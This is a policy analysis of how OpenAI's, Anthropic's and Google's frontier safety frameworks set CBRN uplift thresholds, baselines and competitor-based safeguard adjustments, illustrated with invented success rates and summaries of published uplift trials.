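The choice of measure matters a lot. In an invented example, a model helps 1,000 novices and five expert teams with the same kind of attack, and each novice and each team makes one attempt.

| | 1,000 novices | Five expert teams |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the model | 0.01% | 20% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.11% | 40% |
| Increase in percentage points | 0.1 | 20 |
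| Chance with the model, relative to without | 11 times | 2 times |
| Expected successes without the model | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected successes with the model | 1.1 | 2 |
| Expected successes added | 1 | 1 |

The model raises each expert team's chance of success by 200 times as many percentage points as it raises each novice's, but it multiplies the novices' chances by far more. It adds one expected success in each group, so if every success does the same damage, the added expected harm is equal. An expected-harm test can therefore give the same result for both groups, as long as both are in scope. Under Google's wording, expert teams with modest budgets would probably be in scope, but a rich state's weapons programme would not.

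OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's lower threshold cover only the novices. Even for them, the model might not reach either threshold, since an evaluator could reasonably say that a novice who still fails 99.89% of the time has received no meaningful help. If the weapon is a known one, both companies' higher thresholds do not cover the expert teams either, unless the model could meet OpenAI's separate test of making a regulated biological threat without human intervention.

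The lowest CBRN tier in OpenAI's governance framework includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". This wording limits the uplift to "minor" but doesn't limit how far the barriers can fall. On a literal reading, a model that doubled expert teams' chances of success with a known weapon could stay in the lowest tier.

The tie in the example depends on its invented numbers. If an expert team's attack would do ten times as much damage as a novice's, helping the experts adds ten times as much expected harm as helping the novices. If there are 10,000 novices instead of 1,000, helping them adds ten expected successes instead of one. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the novices' improvement would be almost impossible to measure directly. A trial would need more than 9,000 people in each group, by a standard statistical formula, to have a good chance of detecting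 a rise from 0.01% to 0.11%. About 80 teams in each group would be enough to detect the rise from 20% to 40%, but few trials could recruit that many expert teams.

Focusing on novices still has some advantages. They far outnumber more capable actors, and a company can describe and test a novice threshold without estimating how many terrorists exist. But a developer could comply with the threshold while its model made a small number of capable groups much more dangerous.

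### Google's lower level for less severe attacks

In April 2026 Google added a Tracked Capability Level for CBRN below its main one. A model reaches it by giving low to medium resourced actors uplift that results in "material risk of CBRN attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm". The two levels concern the same actors and differ in the severity of the harm.

Flynn and colleagues explained that the new levels would help Google spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. In September 2025, Google had narrowed its thresholds to the threats that required its strictest measures. The earlier threshold had referred to a "mass casualty event", which could include an attack too small to count as severe. The lower level may therefore restore some of the coverage lost in the September revision.

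A model at the lower level needs safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk and approval from Google's internal governance body before external release. It doesn't need the safety case that Google requires at the main level, and Google doesn't recommend a particular security level for the model's weights. Google says it applies the process in proportion to the risk.

A model at the lower level already poses a risk that Google considers significant. Google also has separate alert thresholds, which give early warning that a model may reach a main level before the next full assessment, even if the model isn't yet dangerous.

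A member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed the new level in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) because it requires action before a risk becomes severe, but criticised Google for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. Google gives no number of deaths or amount of damage for either.

OpenAI's documents define "severe" harm in two very different ways. In its Preparedness Framework, severe harm measured by number of victims starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Its governance framework includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would be severe only under the second definition. If Google used a threshold like the first, a model that made such an attack more likely could reach only the lower level, and Google could release it without a safety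 case.

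## How the choice of baseline moves the trigger

Two evaluators can agree on the actor, the task and the size of difference that counts, but still disagree about which model first needs safeguards because they use different baselines. The following worked example shows how much their conclusions can differ. Its success rates and variations are all invented.

A team of novices attempts a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. One developer releases five models in turn, and the team succeeds 12% of the time with model A, 16% with B, 20% with C, 28% with D and 36% with E. Without these models, the team succeeds 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 5% with the online resources of 2023 excluding AI, 9% with the best AI models of 2023, and 25% with other developers' current public models. A model reaches the threshold if it raises the success rate at least 10 percentage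 points above the baseline.

| Baseline | Success without the model (invented) | Success needed | First model to trigger | Who uses this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 12% | A | OpenAI |
| 2023 online resources, no AI | 5% | 15% | B | Anthropic until 2026, on one reading |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 9% | 19% | C | Anthropic, for novel weapons only |
| Other developers' current public models | 25% | 35% | E | Microsoft in 2025, in part; Amazon, on one reading |
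| The developer's previous model | 12% for B, rising to 28% for E | 22% for B, rising to 38% for E | None | No framework |

The developer needs safeguards from its first release under the 2021 baseline, but under the public baseline it can release four models before it needs any. With the fourth model, the team is 14 times as likely to succeed as it was with the tools of 2021.

If *p* is the team's success with the model, *b* its success with the baseline and *t* the required difference, a model triggers when:

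**p ≥ b + t**

Each point added to *b* raises the level *p* must reach by one point. As long as *p* stays the same, a baseline that includes more resources can delay the trigger but can't bring it forward, and an earlier baseline date usually brings it forward because people had less to work with. But if evaluators give both groups a new tool that works much better with the model than without it, *p* can rise by more than *b*, which can bring the trigger forward.

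The public baseline also needs an assumption about using two models together. Models A, B and C are worse than what the team already has, so the example treats them as adding nothing. It also assumes that D and E are no more useful alongside a rival's model than alone. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, thought that combining two risky models would probably give attackers some extra benefit. If D and a rival's model together took the team to 35%, D would trigger instead of E.

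### Where the frameworks fall

OpenAI's High threshold matches the 2021 baseline. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's framework are harder to place, because it is unclear whether "2023-level online resources" include that year's chatbots. In the example, the trigger is B under one reading and C under the other. Anthropic has since dropped the wording, so no current framework uses the AI-free 2023 baseline.

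The AI models of 2023 now appear only as an example in a footnote to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. That threshold concerns a well-resourced team and depends on whether the model can replace a specialist, so no framework clearly uses the 2023 models as the baseline for novices.

Microsoft came closest to a public baseline that includes AI. In its 2025 framework, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, Microsoft considered uplift beyond existing tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". It made that comparison in the overall assessment that set a model's risk level, but did not include it in the thresholds.

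Amazon's "publicly available research or tools" could also include rivals' chatbots. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study in which Amazon staff and outside specialists gave the comparison group a traditional search engine. That is much closer to a present-day baseline without AI.

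The table has no row for Google's baseline, which is today's world without generative AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar baseline for research in general, defining harmful uplift as the increase beyond what "conventional tools already enable". If ordinary resources have improved a little since 2023, the team might now succeed 6% of the time without AI. Model B would then trigger, with exactly 10 points of uplift. At 7%, Model C would be the first to trigger. Google's reading of its own footnote could easily shift the baseline by one point, depending, for example, on whether it counts web pages that a chatbot helped write.

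### Comparing each model with its predecessor

Each model in the example adds 4 or 8 points over its predecessor. If that is the only comparison, no model triggers the threshold, even though the team's success triples from A to E.

The result also depends on how often the developer releases a model. If it had released D straight after B, D would have added 12 points and needed safeguards. Releasing C in between removes that requirement without making D any less dangerous. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to marginal risk in general, arguing that a developer can keep each increase small by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. The post suggests limiting the rate of increase instead, an idea its author had not seen anyone propose.

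None of the companies' frameworks uses the previous model to decide whether a CBRN threshold has been reached, but companies do use comparisons with earlier models to help decide which models to test. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release externally. Its examples of other models to test include incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones), but only those with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, records two similar rules. One triggered a reassessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and the other brought a quarterly assessment forward if performance had risen sixfold. Other schedules have since replaced both.

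A testing rule can fail in the same way a threshold can if its reference point moves with every release. Suppose a developer retests only after a gain of 10 points. No model in the example gains that much over the previous release, so none would be retested. But D gains 16 points over A, so it would be retested if the developer measured from the last model it fully tested and that model was A.

The race to the bottom described earlier is the same problem under a public baseline. If rivals match each of the developer's models before the next one comes out, the baseline is 12% when B arrives, 16% when C arrives, and so on, and no model crosses the threshold. The developer's own releases have the same effect if they count as public tools. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) noted that it was often unclear whether a baseline with current AI included the company's own systems or only its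 competitors'.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) called this kind of build-up "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warned that every model could look incrementally safe while the total risk became unacceptable, and recommended that developers state which kind of baseline they use. But its two categories may be too coarse. It counts 2023-level technology as a "pre-AI" baseline, although people already had GPT-4 in 2023. In the example, including that year's AI in the baseline moves the trigger by one model.

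People disagree about how quickly small increases in risk add up. The LessWrong post argued that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. A commenter objected that the risks overlap. In the commenter's scenario, three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI that kills everyone unless it is made safe, and each has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to a total risk of about 89%. The post's author accepted that the original analysis was too naive, but thought it was more accurate when the risks are small.

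The weapons uplift from similar models overlaps, so ten equally good chatbots don't give a novice ten times as much help as one. Uplift does accumulate in a series like A to E, because each model is better than the last. The accumulation argument is therefore strongest against a baseline that moves up as models improve, and weaker when applied to many similar models.

A late trigger may also be the right result if the aim is to measure what one release changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes this view, holding that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But it also cautions that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm could follow, and it asks developers to retest after material changes to the model, its tools or how they release it.

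### When the threshold is a ratio

A developer could instead require the model to make success some number of times as likely. If the required ratio is *r*, a model triggers when:

**p ≥ r × b**

With a required ratio of three, the same invented success rates give different answers.

| Baseline | Success without the model (invented) | Success needed | First model to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 6% | A |
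| 2023 online resources, no AI | 5% | 15% | B |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 9% | 27% | D |
| Other developers' current public models | 25% | 75% | None |
| The developer's previous model | 12% for B, rising to 28% for E | 36% for B, rising to 84% for E | None |

The two tests give different results because one adds a fixed amount to the baseline and the other multiplies it. They require the same success rate when *b* = *t* / (*r* − 1) = 10 / 2, or 5%. Below that baseline, the ratio test is easier to meet. With the tools of 2021, a model that took the team to 8% would meet the ratio test but not the difference test. Above 5%, the ratio test is harder to meet, and each extra point in the baseline raises the success rate it requires by three points, compared with one point for the difference test. Once the baseline passes one in three, no model can meet the ratio test, because the required success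 rate would exceed 100%.

A ratio threshold is especially permissive when each model is compared with its predecessor. If each release multiplies novices' success rate by 2.9, the rate rises from 1% to 71% after four releases, yet none of those models meets a required ratio of three.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. That is a good reason to prefer differences to ratios, but the advice concerns total harm, and a tiny rise in each person's chance of success can still matter when many people try, as in the earlier example of 1,000 novices. A ratio would detect that rise, but it would also detect the same rise when hardly anyone tries.

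None of the companies specifies a difference or a ratio in its main CBRN thresholds. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues used a difference, counting uplift as material if it was statistically significant and came to at least 10% of a measure's range. One such measure was experts' estimate of the likelihood that a step in an attack plan would succeed. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the minimum is 10 percentage points. The model had to meet both conditions for plans participants wrote with its help from the start and for plans they first wrote without it and then revised.

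Requiring statistical significance makes a rich baseline still harder to beat. By a standard formula, a trial that only counts successes needs about 100 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 12%, and about 325 for a rise from 25% to 35%. A developer with a small trial could therefore miss the same 10-point uplift more often under a public baseline than under a 2021 one.

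### When the baseline hardly matters

Under a difference test, two baselines give different results only if some model clears the lower bar and misses the higher one. The 2021 tools and the AI-free resources of 2023 set bars of 12% and 15%, and only model A falls between them. If A had taken the team to 15%, it would have been the trigger under both baselines, and if it had taken them only to 11%, B would have been. The bars would nearly coincide for a task so hard that the team almost always fails under every baseline.

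Some evidence indicates that two of the baselines were close for at least one kind of task. The think tank RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. According to Gupta and colleagues, the plans showed no statistically significant difference in viability. This suggests that adding 2023 AI to a 2023 baseline might not change much, although 15 teams are too few to rule out a modest effect, and planning is only part of carrying out an attack.

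The size of the required difference can matter more than the baseline date. The next table uses the same invented success rates and changes only how many points count as "meaningful".

| Required difference (invented) | Tools of 2021 | 2023 resources, no AI | Best AI models of 2023 | Current public models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | A | A | B | E |
| 10 points | A | B | C | E |
| 20 points | D | D | E | None |
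| 30 points | E | E | None | None |

Moving the no-AI baseline from 2021 to 2023 delays the trigger by at most one model. OpenAI's wording allows "meaningful" to be read as either 10 or 20 points, and under the 2021 baseline, using 20 instead of 10 delays the trigger by three models.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticized Amazon's "material uplift" for having no defined size and asked for quantitative thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed setting CBRN thresholds at roughly a "substantial" level of risk, to leave some margin of safety before a "severe" one. In the example, adding such a margin means requiring a smaller difference. Cutting the required difference from 10 points to 5 brings the trigger forward from C to B under the baseline that includes 2023's AI models.

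An early baseline date therefore doesn't guarantee a strict threshold. A developer that uses the tools of 2021 and requires 20 points would first need safeguards at model D. A developer that lets the team use the best AI models of 2023 but requires only 10 points would need them one model sooner, at C.

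## Comparison with other developers' models after the threshold is reached

Once a model reaches a threshold, its developer has to decide how strong the safeguards must be, and it may use a second counterfactual to do so. To apply the threshold, evaluators considered what a person could do without the model. When choosing safeguards, the developer can consider what would happen if it held the model back while other companies' models stayed available. A developer can therefore take rival models into account at this stage even if it left them out of its threshold. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, and defines it as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

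### What a poorly protected rival changes

Suppose a novice succeeds at some harmful project 5% of the time without AI and 25% of the time with a capable model's full help. One company has such a model, with safeguards that stop 90% of attackers from getting that help. A rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 20%. Attackers try both models, and failing with one doesn't change their chances with the other. If *s* is the share of attackers the company stops and *r* the share the rival stops, then:

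**P(success) = 0.05 + 0.20 × (1 − s × r)**

No attacker can use an unreleased model, so its share of attackers stopped is 1. The table shows the results, including a case where the company relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 25% of attackers. All the figures are invented.

| The company's model | Novice's success with no rival model | Novice's success after the rival's release |
|---|---|---|
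| Held back | 5% | 21% |
| Released, safeguards stop 90% | 7% | 21.4% |
| Released, safeguards stop 25% | 20% | 24% |

Relaxing the safeguards adds 13 percentage points to the novice's chance of success when there is no rival, but only 2.6 points after the rival's release. The release therefore removes most of the benefit of the company's stricter safeguards.

The result depends on how far the two sets of safeguards stop the same people. If everyone who can get past the company's safeguards can also get past the rival's, the company's model adds nothing, and success stays at 21% even with the relaxed safeguards. The overlap is probably partial, because a trick that works on one chatbot may fail on another, but a skilled attacker is likely to beat both.

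### OpenAI's three conditions

OpenAI covers this case in section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework. Another frontier developer might develop or release a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of risk, on three conditions:

- The adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
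- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

In the example, safeguards that stop 25% of attackers are more protective than the rival's, so they meet the third condition. They could still fail the first, because relaxing them adds 2.6 percentage points to the novice's chance of success. As with the threshold, it is unclear whether that increase is "meaningful".

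The third condition also continues to apply. If the rival later improves its safeguards to stop 60% of attackers, OpenAI has to stop more than 60% to "keep" its own more protective.

thezvi thought the clause gave good incentives if everyone could agree on what counts as dangerous, and liked the public acknowledgement. But thezvi wanted OpenAI to name the other company and explain what it was doing wrong. Thezvi also suggested that a trusted third party should confirm two things: that OpenAI's model was no more capable than the rival's, and that its protections included all of the rival's and more.

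The check on capability would fill a gap in the clause, which requires only that the rival has reached High or Critical. Each level covers a wide range of models, so a rival that had barely reached High could give OpenAI grounds to relax the safeguards on a much stronger model. Only the first condition could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

It is also difficult to judge which safeguards are "more protective". A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it very unclear what level of assurance against misuse OpenAI's own High standard requires. Comparing that standard with a competitor's safeguards is even harder because competitors don't publish everything they do to prevent misuse.

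OpenAI's framework also has a less visible route to weaker safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI attaches none of section 4.3's three conditions to this review, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without anyone announcing an adjustment. It is sensible to read section 4.3 as governing any such relaxation, because its conditions would otherwise be easy to avoid, but OpenAI doesn't say so in the text.

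Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The wording allows this because Section 4.3 covers Critical capability. However, the section lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, not drop them, and only under the same conditions as for High capability.

OpenAI's separate framework for its legal duties may limit how much OpenAI can use the clause. Under that framework, OpenAI decides whether to accept the remaining risk based on the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework lists "insights from other deployed models" as a source for risk assessments, but its passage on accepting risk makes no exception for cases where a competitor is careless.

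### Anthropic's escape clause and its replacement

Anthropic's provision for reckless rivals was originally narrow. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, traces it to the 2023 policy, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

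The second version widened this considerably. Under a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that in that case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

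In the example, Anthropic could have used this footnote even before the rival's release, if it was imminent. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic didn't promise to stay more protective than the rival, so it could have matched the rival's 20%. The footnote was part of the rule on policy changes, which required board approval, so lowering the safeguards presumably would have too.

Version 3.0 removed the footnote. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors didn't match them. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and commits to going further only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

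For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's current policy is stricter than the old one in the example. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections whatever competitors do, so it would have to revise the policy before relaxing them in response to the rival's release.

A rival developer's release matters more for novel weapons, because Anthropic's own plans for that threshold fall short of what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommended safeguards would probably include security at RAND's Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. If Anthropic released a model without meeting the recommendation, the rival's release could be part of the justification.

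Anthropic then has to publish more, but only if it determines that the absolute risk from the industry's systems is high and it is relying partly on marginal risk. Its Risk Report must cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how much the comparison influenced its assessment
- the benefits of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can approve it. Williams and Freund describe the stricter rule as covering any decision based "partly" on marginal risk, which is broader than the wording of version 3.4. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides when a partial role becomes a major one.

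Anthropic has also made three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to models past its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will delay development as needed to meet a high standard of its own if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither condition is met in the example, because the rival is equally capable, which means Anthropic has no lead, and poorly protected, which means not all competitors can make that case. The third commitment would still apply. If any competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it.

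### Google's test of added risk

Google compares its model with other developers' models as part of its ordinary decision about whether to release it. It considers its safeguards adequate if they reduce "the increase in likelihood of harm" from the release to an acceptable level. This assessment takes into account what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, Google expects its own release to add little risk.

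In the example, releasing the model with relaxed safeguards raises a novice's chance of success by 15 percentage points without a rival's release (from 5% to 20%), but by only 3 points after one (from 21% to 24%). If Google would accept an increase of 3 points but not 15, the relaxed safeguards would be adequate only because of the rival's release.

Google's usual review before release would still apply, but the company would not have to announce that a competitor had influenced the decision. It also does not promise to stay more protective than the competitor, although that is a premise of one of its examples. The same example refers to a "non-Google" model, which suggests that Google can't cite its own earlier releases as justification.

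Google makes a similar allowance for the security of model weights. It may recommend less security if the model's capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. A rival's model with poor filters but well-guarded weights would not count as one of these public models.

Google doesn't list other developers' models as a factor when it judges deployment safeguards for models that can automate AI research. This makes sense because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make a misbehaving model inside Google any less dangerous. Other developers' models matter more for misuse, since an attacker whom one chatbot refuses can try another.

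| Framework | What it permits after the rival's release | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Weaker safeguards in biology and chemistry | No meaningful rise in overall risk, public acknowledgement, and stronger safeguards than the rival's |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | Weaker required safeguards | Acknowledging the overall risk and pressing for US regulation |
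| Anthropic, version 3.4, known weapons | No weakening | Existing protections or better |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, novel weapons | Using the rival to justify falling short of the industry-wide standard | Existing protections over more uses, plus disclosure and sometimes board and trust approval |
| Google, version 3.1 | Weaker safeguards, if the added risk is acceptable | Risk assessment, safety case at the main level, and internal approval |

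### The collective-action argument

Anthropic gives the fullest argument for taking competitors into account:

1. What matters to society is the total risk from all developers.
2. If one developer pauses to put safeguards in place while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The careful developer then loses its ability to do safety research and to advance the public benefit.
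4. So a promise to keep its own risk low regardless of what others do could make the world less safe.

Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, used the same argument for dropping the commitment to pause, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026).

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competition makes safety conditional on what rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A simplified evolutionary model reproduced the pattern with a few conditional strategies. People playing an idealised game are very different from companies with boards and lawyers, so the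 experiment is weak evidence of how often a developer would use one of these clauses, but it does suggest that developers who are behind would be the most tempted to do so.

The third step of Anthropic's argument is the easiest to dispute. It assumes that the careful developer does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by adding to the race, and every developer has an interest in believing this about itself.

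Even if we accept that step, the argument justifies refusing to pause much better than it justifies weakening biological safeguards. A company that filters dangerous biology questions annoys some users and spends some money, but it can keep training new models. Anthropic's policy fits this distinction, since it keeps existing filters unconditionally and makes only the more burdensome measures depend on what other developers do. OpenAI and Google let a rival's behaviour affect the filters themselves, where the argument is weaker.

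Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company can more easily admit that its model is dangerous if it has some flexibility in how it responds. This is a good reason to consider competitors' models after the threshold is reached rather than in the threshold's definition.

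### When every developer can point to another

Under Anthropic's old footnote, two companies could each have relaxed their safeguards by citing the other. Once the first had done so, the second could have cited it as a poorly protected rival. Google's text doesn't rule this out either.

OpenAI's third condition is a partial remedy. Two companies can't each be more protective than the other, so if every company adopted the condition and measured protection in the same way, safeguards could fall only to just above those of the least careful developer, which could still be very low. But companies measure protection differently, so each might sincerely believe its own safeguards were better, which is why thezvi wanted an outside check. Thezvi also thought the clause would be easy to use as an excuse when it didn't apply, especially if the competitor was well behind.

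The accumulation objection takes a different form here than it did for thresholds. In the example with relaxed safeguards, the company can truthfully claim that its release added 3 points to the novice's chance of success, because the chance would have been 21% without it. The rival can just as truthfully claim that its model added 4, because the chance would have been 20% without that model. Together, those claims account for only 7 of the 19 points that the two models added. Neither company's marginal analysis includes the other 12, because either model alone would have added them.

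TuttoTech reported that some observers feared Anthropic's more flexible policy would let risk rise gradually, without any single event that would cause alarm. Anthropic addresses this concern by promising to acknowledge high absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. In the example, it would have to address the full 24%, which is better than reporting only the 3 points. But Williams and Freund doubt that a report in which a developer admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release would provoke the reaction that a pause would have.

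Thezvi described the main change in version 3 as the end of Anthropic's commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". The change was smaller than it looked because the old footnote already allowed much of this, though many people had taken the commitment to be firm. Thezvi also objected that if the industry-wide recommendations describe what it takes to keep everyone safe, then anything less from Anthropic must be insufficient. Anthropic would largely agree, since it argues that no single company can ensure safety across the industry, but that doesn't explain why it shouldn't meet the recommendations itself when it can.

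Williams and Freund liked the new policy more as they studied it. They thought the collective-action problem was real, and that keeping the old promise alongside an escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. They preferred an open admission, but worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent in return.

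### Whether the exclusion at the trigger survives

Google and OpenAI both exclude rivals' current models from their capability thresholds but consider them when judging safeguards. Doing so can undo much of what a developer achieved by excluding those models from the threshold. Anthropic excluded rival models in 2023 because a competitor's recklessness shouldn't excuse its own, and that reason also applies to the choice of safeguards.

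Because the frameworks consider competitors' models only after a threshold is reached, a developer still has to justify any weakness in its safeguards. How useful this is depends on who sees the justification. OpenAI has to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, while Google does not have to disclose one outside the company. Anthropic has to publish its reasoning when the disclosure rule applies, but it requires an outside review only if the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and is significantly redacted, or if the trust asks for one.

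The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition of marginal risk is also somewhat questionable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that whether people can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers choose and how they test them. By that account, a competitor's weak safeguards are a choice that somebody could change.

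Williams and Freund similarly concluded that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that its efforts in early 2026 seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning called for. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In June 2026 it proposed tests modelled on aviation safety that would let the government block or reverse a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal that month could not block a release. If a government did block the rival's model in the example, the company's stricter safeguards would again lower a novice's chance of success by 13 points instead of 2.6.

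## What companies measured and how they decided

The worked examples used invented success rates because real ones are scarce. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so in most trials participants write a plan and specialists grade it. In one large trial, participants instead did harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Whoever runs a trial decides what the comparison group may use, and that choice becomes the baseline in practice, even if the company's framework specifies a different one.

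### Planning trials in 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, OpenAI published one of the first large trials, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and asked them questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised average completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues cite this work as an evaluation without a control group, which appears to be a mistake.

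The students gained less than the experts, although they more closely matched the novices in OpenAI's later High threshold. But the experts had the advantage of a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. OpenAI's framework at the time compared models with existing resources such as search engines, which is roughly what the comparison group had.

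The RAND trial also tested models from 2023, and its result was similarly inconclusive (P = 0.64). P is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the models had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

Anthropic found a much bigger gap when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the comparison group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 percentage points, which made the Opus 4 score 2.53 times as high. These scores can't go straight into the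 uplift formula because they measure the share of marks a plan earned, not its probability of working.

### Why Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Opus 4

Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the added risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The measured ratio for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but with so few participants the true ratio could easily have been above it. If the true averages were 20% and 65%, for example, the ratio would be 3.25. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

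The upper figure was an odd choice if Anthropic meant it to apply to scores on this trial, because five times the 25% baseline is 125%, which no model could score. Any ratio test has this problem when the baseline is high.

Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to act unless it had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. In May 2025 the company announced that it had activated the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had already begun work on the safeguards because it expected a coming model to need them, although Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not.

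Anthropic acted because it could not rule out that its model had reached the threshold. It did not claim to have found enough uplift over its stated baseline of 2023-level online resources to meet the threshold. It had some evidence of uplift over that baseline, because a gap measured against the 2025 internet probably understates the gap against the 2023 internet.

The time limit is a bigger mismatch. Anthropic's policy allowed the attacker up to a year, but the trial lasted two days. With a year, the comparison group might have read enough to close much of the gap, or the group with Claude might have solved problems that nobody reaches in two days.

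### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A better plan doesn't necessarily lead to better laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the laboratory work directly. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and about half were studying a biological science. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together model how biologists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and how to use chatbots.

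Both groups could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked language models on the comparison group's laptops and on the network. The other group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 76 people in the comparison group later reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

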